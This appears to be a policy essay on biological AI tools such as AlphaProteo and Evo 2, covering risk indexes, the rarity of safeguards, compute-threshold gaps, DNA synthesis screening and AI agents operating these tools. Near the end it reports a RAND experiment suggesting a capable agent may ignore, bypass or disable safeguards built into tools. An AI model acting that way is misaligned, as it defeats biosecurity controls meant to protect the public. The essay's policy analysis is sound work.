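Many biological tools work with proteins, which are chains of amino acids that fold into complicated shapes. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from the order of its amino acids. With design tools, a researcher instead specifies what a protein should do, such as attach to a particular molecule, and the tool proposes a sequence. Chan and colleagues report that proteins designed with AlphaProteo, another Google DeepMind tool, attached to seven test targets 3 to 300 times as strongly as proteins from earlier methods.

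Other tools predict the effects of mutations. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used them to estimate which mutations would let the virus escape people's immunity, and to speed up work on vaccines. The same kind of prediction could in principle help someone make a more dangerous virus.

Biological tools are usually harder to use than chatbots. Users may have to choose the right program, prepare data in a special format, type commands and interpret technical output, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026). The tools are also trained on different data. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* (February 2026) surveyed 1,196 models and found that the most common source was the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures. Most of the models had between tens of millions and a few billion parameters (the numbers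 that training adjusts), which is small by current standards.

The most important difference for safeguards is that developers can train a chatbot to refuse requests. Users tell it what they want in words, and developers can also screen its answers. A biological tool typically receives a sequence and returns a sequence or a score. Chan and colleagues point out that these models cannot recognise a user's intent or refuse a request, so most of the protection has to come from outside the model.

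### The RAND Europe and CLTR index

In September 2025, CLTR and RAND Europe published a Global Risk Index for specialised biological tools. Zakaria (2026) sets out the method in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*. The researchers divided the field into eight categories, such as protein engineering, vaccine design and the prediction of pathogens' properties. They found 1,131 tools (Chan and colleagues give the total as 1,107) and chose 57 of the most advanced for closer study. They rated each one on how useful its abilities would be for misuse, how mature it was and how easily people could get it.

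RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 tools "Red", which indicates high concern, and 15 "Amber", which calls for a case-by-case follow-up assessment. The other 29 needed no immediate action.

The index is often cited to show how freely available high-concern tools are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* and Chan and colleagues both report that 61.5% of these tools were fully open source, so anyone could download, run and alter them. That is only eight of 13 tools, and one more or fewer would change the percentage by almost eight points. The rating method may also have raised the figure. Availability counted towards a tool's rating, so an open tool was more likely to be rated Red than an equally capable closed one.

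The researchers also found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how accessible it was. This result is quoted less often but is more informative, because riskier tools should have been harder to get if developers had been holding them back.

A Red rating means that a tool deserves a closer look, but does not prove that it is dangerous. Zakaria lists hands-on testing of the priority tools as an urgent next step. Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues note in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index does not name the tools it rated. Withholding the names avoids advertising the tools to people who might misuse them, but it prevents outsiders from checking the ratings.

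Very few biological tools have safeguards of any kind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey that found them in 3% of 375 tools. A 2025 count at Epoch AI, reported in Villalobos and Atanasov's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, similarly found safeguards in fewer than 3% of more than 360 models. Epoch AI's larger survey found a share of 3.2%, but it included frontier language models, 95% of which had safeguards. Among the other models, the share was 1.4%, or about 17 of them.

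These percentages probably overstate the problem, because many of the tools have no obvious harmful use and need little protection. Epoch AI also used a language model to extract most of the information from papers. Its staff checked every entry that reported safeguards, but they checked entries that reported none only for notable models, so they may have missed some safeguards. Villalobos and Atanasov add that the most capable models tended to have more protection. However, reported safeguards may not be very effective. The developers of Evo 2, a large model that reads and generates DNA, left viruses known to infect humans out of its training data, but other researchers later restored a modest part of the missing ability.

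### Why compute thresholds miss these tools

President Biden's 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times lower than its general threshold (Federal Register, 2023). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and California's law has no lower threshold for biological models.

Evo 2 shows what difference the lower figure made. It comes from the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research centre, and is among the largest biological models. According to Epoch AI it has 40 billion parameters, and Chan and colleagues report that its developers trained it on about nine trillion base pairs, the units of DNA. A common rule of thumb allows six operations for each parameter and each unit of data:

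6 × (4 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × (9 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

The estimate is rough, but Evo 2 would fall below the biological threshold only if the estimate were about 20 times too high, and it would reach the general threshold only if the estimate were almost 50 times too low.

| Model or rule | Training operations |
|---|---|
| Smallest biological models with a reported figure | 10<sup>17</sup> |
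| 2023 order, models trained mainly on biological sequences | 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Evo 2 (estimate) | 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| European Union, presumption of systemic risk | 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 2023 order, all other models; California's SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> |

Even the lower threshold left gaps in reporting. The order required "companies" to report, but universities and research institutes build most biological tools, so it is doubtful that the Arc Institute would have had to report Evo 2. Many tools would also have fallen far below the threshold. Epoch AI has compute figures for only a small share of the models it surveyed, but the lowest is a millionth of 10<sup>23</sup>.

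Legislators could lower the threshold further, but it would soon cover student projects, since a training run of 10<sup>17</sup> operations takes roughly a day on a single graphics chip. A lower threshold would also not necessarily cover the right tools. Epoch AI thinks that progress in this field depends more on the quantity and quality of data than on compute. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports that purpose-built tools still do better than large biological models at specific tasks. A compute threshold could therefore cover Evo 2 but miss a much smaller program that was better at the one prediction an attacker needed.

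GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* also notes that biological tools come from many research groups under different legal systems, which makes both self-regulation and enforcement harder. Zakaria counted tools from 76 countries, and the 57 most advanced came from 24 countries. By contrast, a handful of companies make the leading language models, and governments can negotiate with all of them.

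Company frameworks can in principle do better than compute thresholds, because a developer can apply its own policy to any model it builds. The framework of G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, includes biological risks and "autonomous operations in specialised fields", according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches new AI safety framework* (2025). That wording could cover a biological tool, although it lists kinds of risk without specifying which kinds of system count. Some developers also limit access without any threshold requiring it. Google DeepMind offers AlphaProteo only to selected researchers. But these company policies and access limits don't bind a university that publishes its own tool.

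### From a design to a living organism

A pathogen designed on a computer has to be built before it can infect anyone. Chan and colleagues know of no published study in which researchers used AI to design a new human pathogen and then showed in a laboratory that it worked. In the nearest result, researchers used Evo models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs produced working viruses. These viruses are very simple and have been studied for decades. To cause an epidemic, a pathogen would need several properties at once, including the ability to multiply in people and to spread between them, and a tool that predicts one of these properties does not provide the others.

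The tools also make many mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI-generated designs often fail, so researchers have to make and test them to find the few that work. According to NTI, recent evaluations found that large biological models still struggle to predict the effects of mutations in viruses, and do badly on cases unlike their training data. The review *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that neither the chatbots nor the biological tools of the time posed an immediate risk. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Steph Guerra, the lead author of a RAND study on safeguards, said that AI abilities were advancing very fast but "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

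The need for laboratory skill may be a weaker safeguard against misuse of specialised biological tools than against a novice with a chatbot. People who can use a protein-design tool without help have often studied biology, and some work in laboratories, so the trials in which novices failed at practical tasks are weak evidence of what these users could do. The main protection against trained biologists is that hardly any of them want to start an epidemic.

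Laboratories commonly order physical DNA from companies that make it to specification. As a further check, these companies can compare each order with a list of known hazards and verify the customer's identity. Such screening has an advantage over every threshold discussed so far because it works the same way whether the sequence came from a frontier model, a small university tool or a textbook, so nobody has to decide first which AI systems are dangerous.

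Most screening systems look for similarity to known hazards, so they can miss a protein that a design tool has given an unfamiliar sequence but the same function. Microsoft researchers showed that existing software failed to detect some redesigned versions of proteins of concern. They disclosed the problem responsibly, and revised software caught substantially more of the redesigned proteins. The Frontier Model Forum expects that screening companies will need to keep adapting as design tools improve. Some laboratories can also make DNA on their own machines, so Chan and colleagues want manufacturers to build screening into the equipment.

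The US government has been slow to require screening. Biden ordered officials to write a framework that would "encourage" companies to screen. Teran (2026), who wrote NTI's scan, described the first serious bipartisan bill in Congress to make screening mandatory. Until such a law passes, companies that screen bear a cost that competitors can avoid by not screening.

### Agents that operate the tools

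An AI agent, which is a language model that can plan and use other software, can now run a biological tool on a person's behalf. It is therefore becoming less accurate to treat biological tools and language models as separate systems, as much of the argument so far does. The Frontier Model Forum published its brief on this combination on 31 July 2026.

The brief describes two dangers. The first is that agents lower the barriers to using the tools. A person who could not choose the right program or interpret its output can ask an agent to do both, so people gain access to existing abilities even if the science does not advance. The second is that agents raise the ceiling of harm. They might help an expert combine several tools to produce designs that were previously impractical.

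The first danger has better evidence than the second. The forum cites a RAND assessment from June 2026 that found agents can already select and operate several biological tools, at least for the initial steps. Chan and colleagues describe a test in which every agent beat the median human expert at tasks such as designing fragments of DNA and automating laboratory work. In follow-up experiments, an OpenAI model wrote instructions that led a laboratory robot to assemble DNA correctly. They also report that Claude designed proteins without human direction, and that the designs worked when researchers tested them. The forum presents the second danger mostly as a possibility.

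If agents make specialised tools easy to use, lack of skill will no longer keep novices out. The most immediate risk, according to the Belfer Center, is that language models and open-source biological tools together replace some of the experience people once needed. Zakaria warns that fixed regulatory categories miss risks that arise when two kinds of system interact.

Agents also complicate testing for capability thresholds. Suppose a language model can design a useful protein only when connected to a free design tool. A developer that tests only the model will place it below the threshold, even though customers can connect the tool in an afternoon. OpenAI's middle CBRN tier depends on what a novice could achieve with the model's help, which seems to require testing the model together with the tools a novice could get. The Frontier Model Forum recommends such combined tests. It also wants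 developers to monitor which tools an agent calls and what it does over a long task, since each message may look harmless on its own.

A frontier framework can therefore cover biological tools indirectly, when people use them through the developer's agent. It has no effect on an expert who runs a tool directly, or on anyone who connects one to an open-weight model. The forum cites a RAND experiment from July 2026 which suggests that safeguards inside individual tools are unlikely to be enough either, because a capable agent may ignore, bypass or disable them.

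The distinction between general-purpose AI and specialised biological tools was never perfectly clear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts some large biological models as general-purpose AI because people can adapt them to many tasks within biology. A court might read California's definition of a frontier model differently, but this hardly matters for now because even Evo 2 is far below the state's compute threshold.

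### The criticism these tools support

Biological tools are among the best evidence that frontier rules have a gap in scope. An engineered epidemic is the standard example of what the thresholds are for, and it would exceed any severity floor. Yet the rules leave these tools out because they are too small or too specialised, which has little to do with how much harm they could help cause. Defenders can answer complaints about face matching by saying that the harm is too small for a catastrophic-risk rule or that other laws deal with it, but neither answer works for biological tools.

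Specialised biological tools are not evidence that the thresholds ignore present harm, because the danger they pose is mostly prospective, as it is with chatbots and pathogens. Nobody is known to have hurt anyone with a weapon designed using one, and the tools are now used mainly for research, including work on medicines and vaccines. Critics who want policy to follow documented injuries, as Hanna and Bender do, have no more reason to regulate protein design than a chatbot's knowledge of virology. Closing this gap would direct more attention to possible catastrophes, and measures such as DNA screening would not prevent present harms like the jailing of Angela Lipps.

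Regulation would also do harm now, because restricting a mutation predictor slows the people who use it to prepare vaccines. Smith and colleagues thought the risks were too poorly understood for a well-targeted law. They recommended regular assessments, research into safeguards and voluntary guidelines for developers. RAND is now building an observatory to keep the index's ratings up to date. It will include a calculator that developers can use voluntarily to estimate the risk of their own tools.
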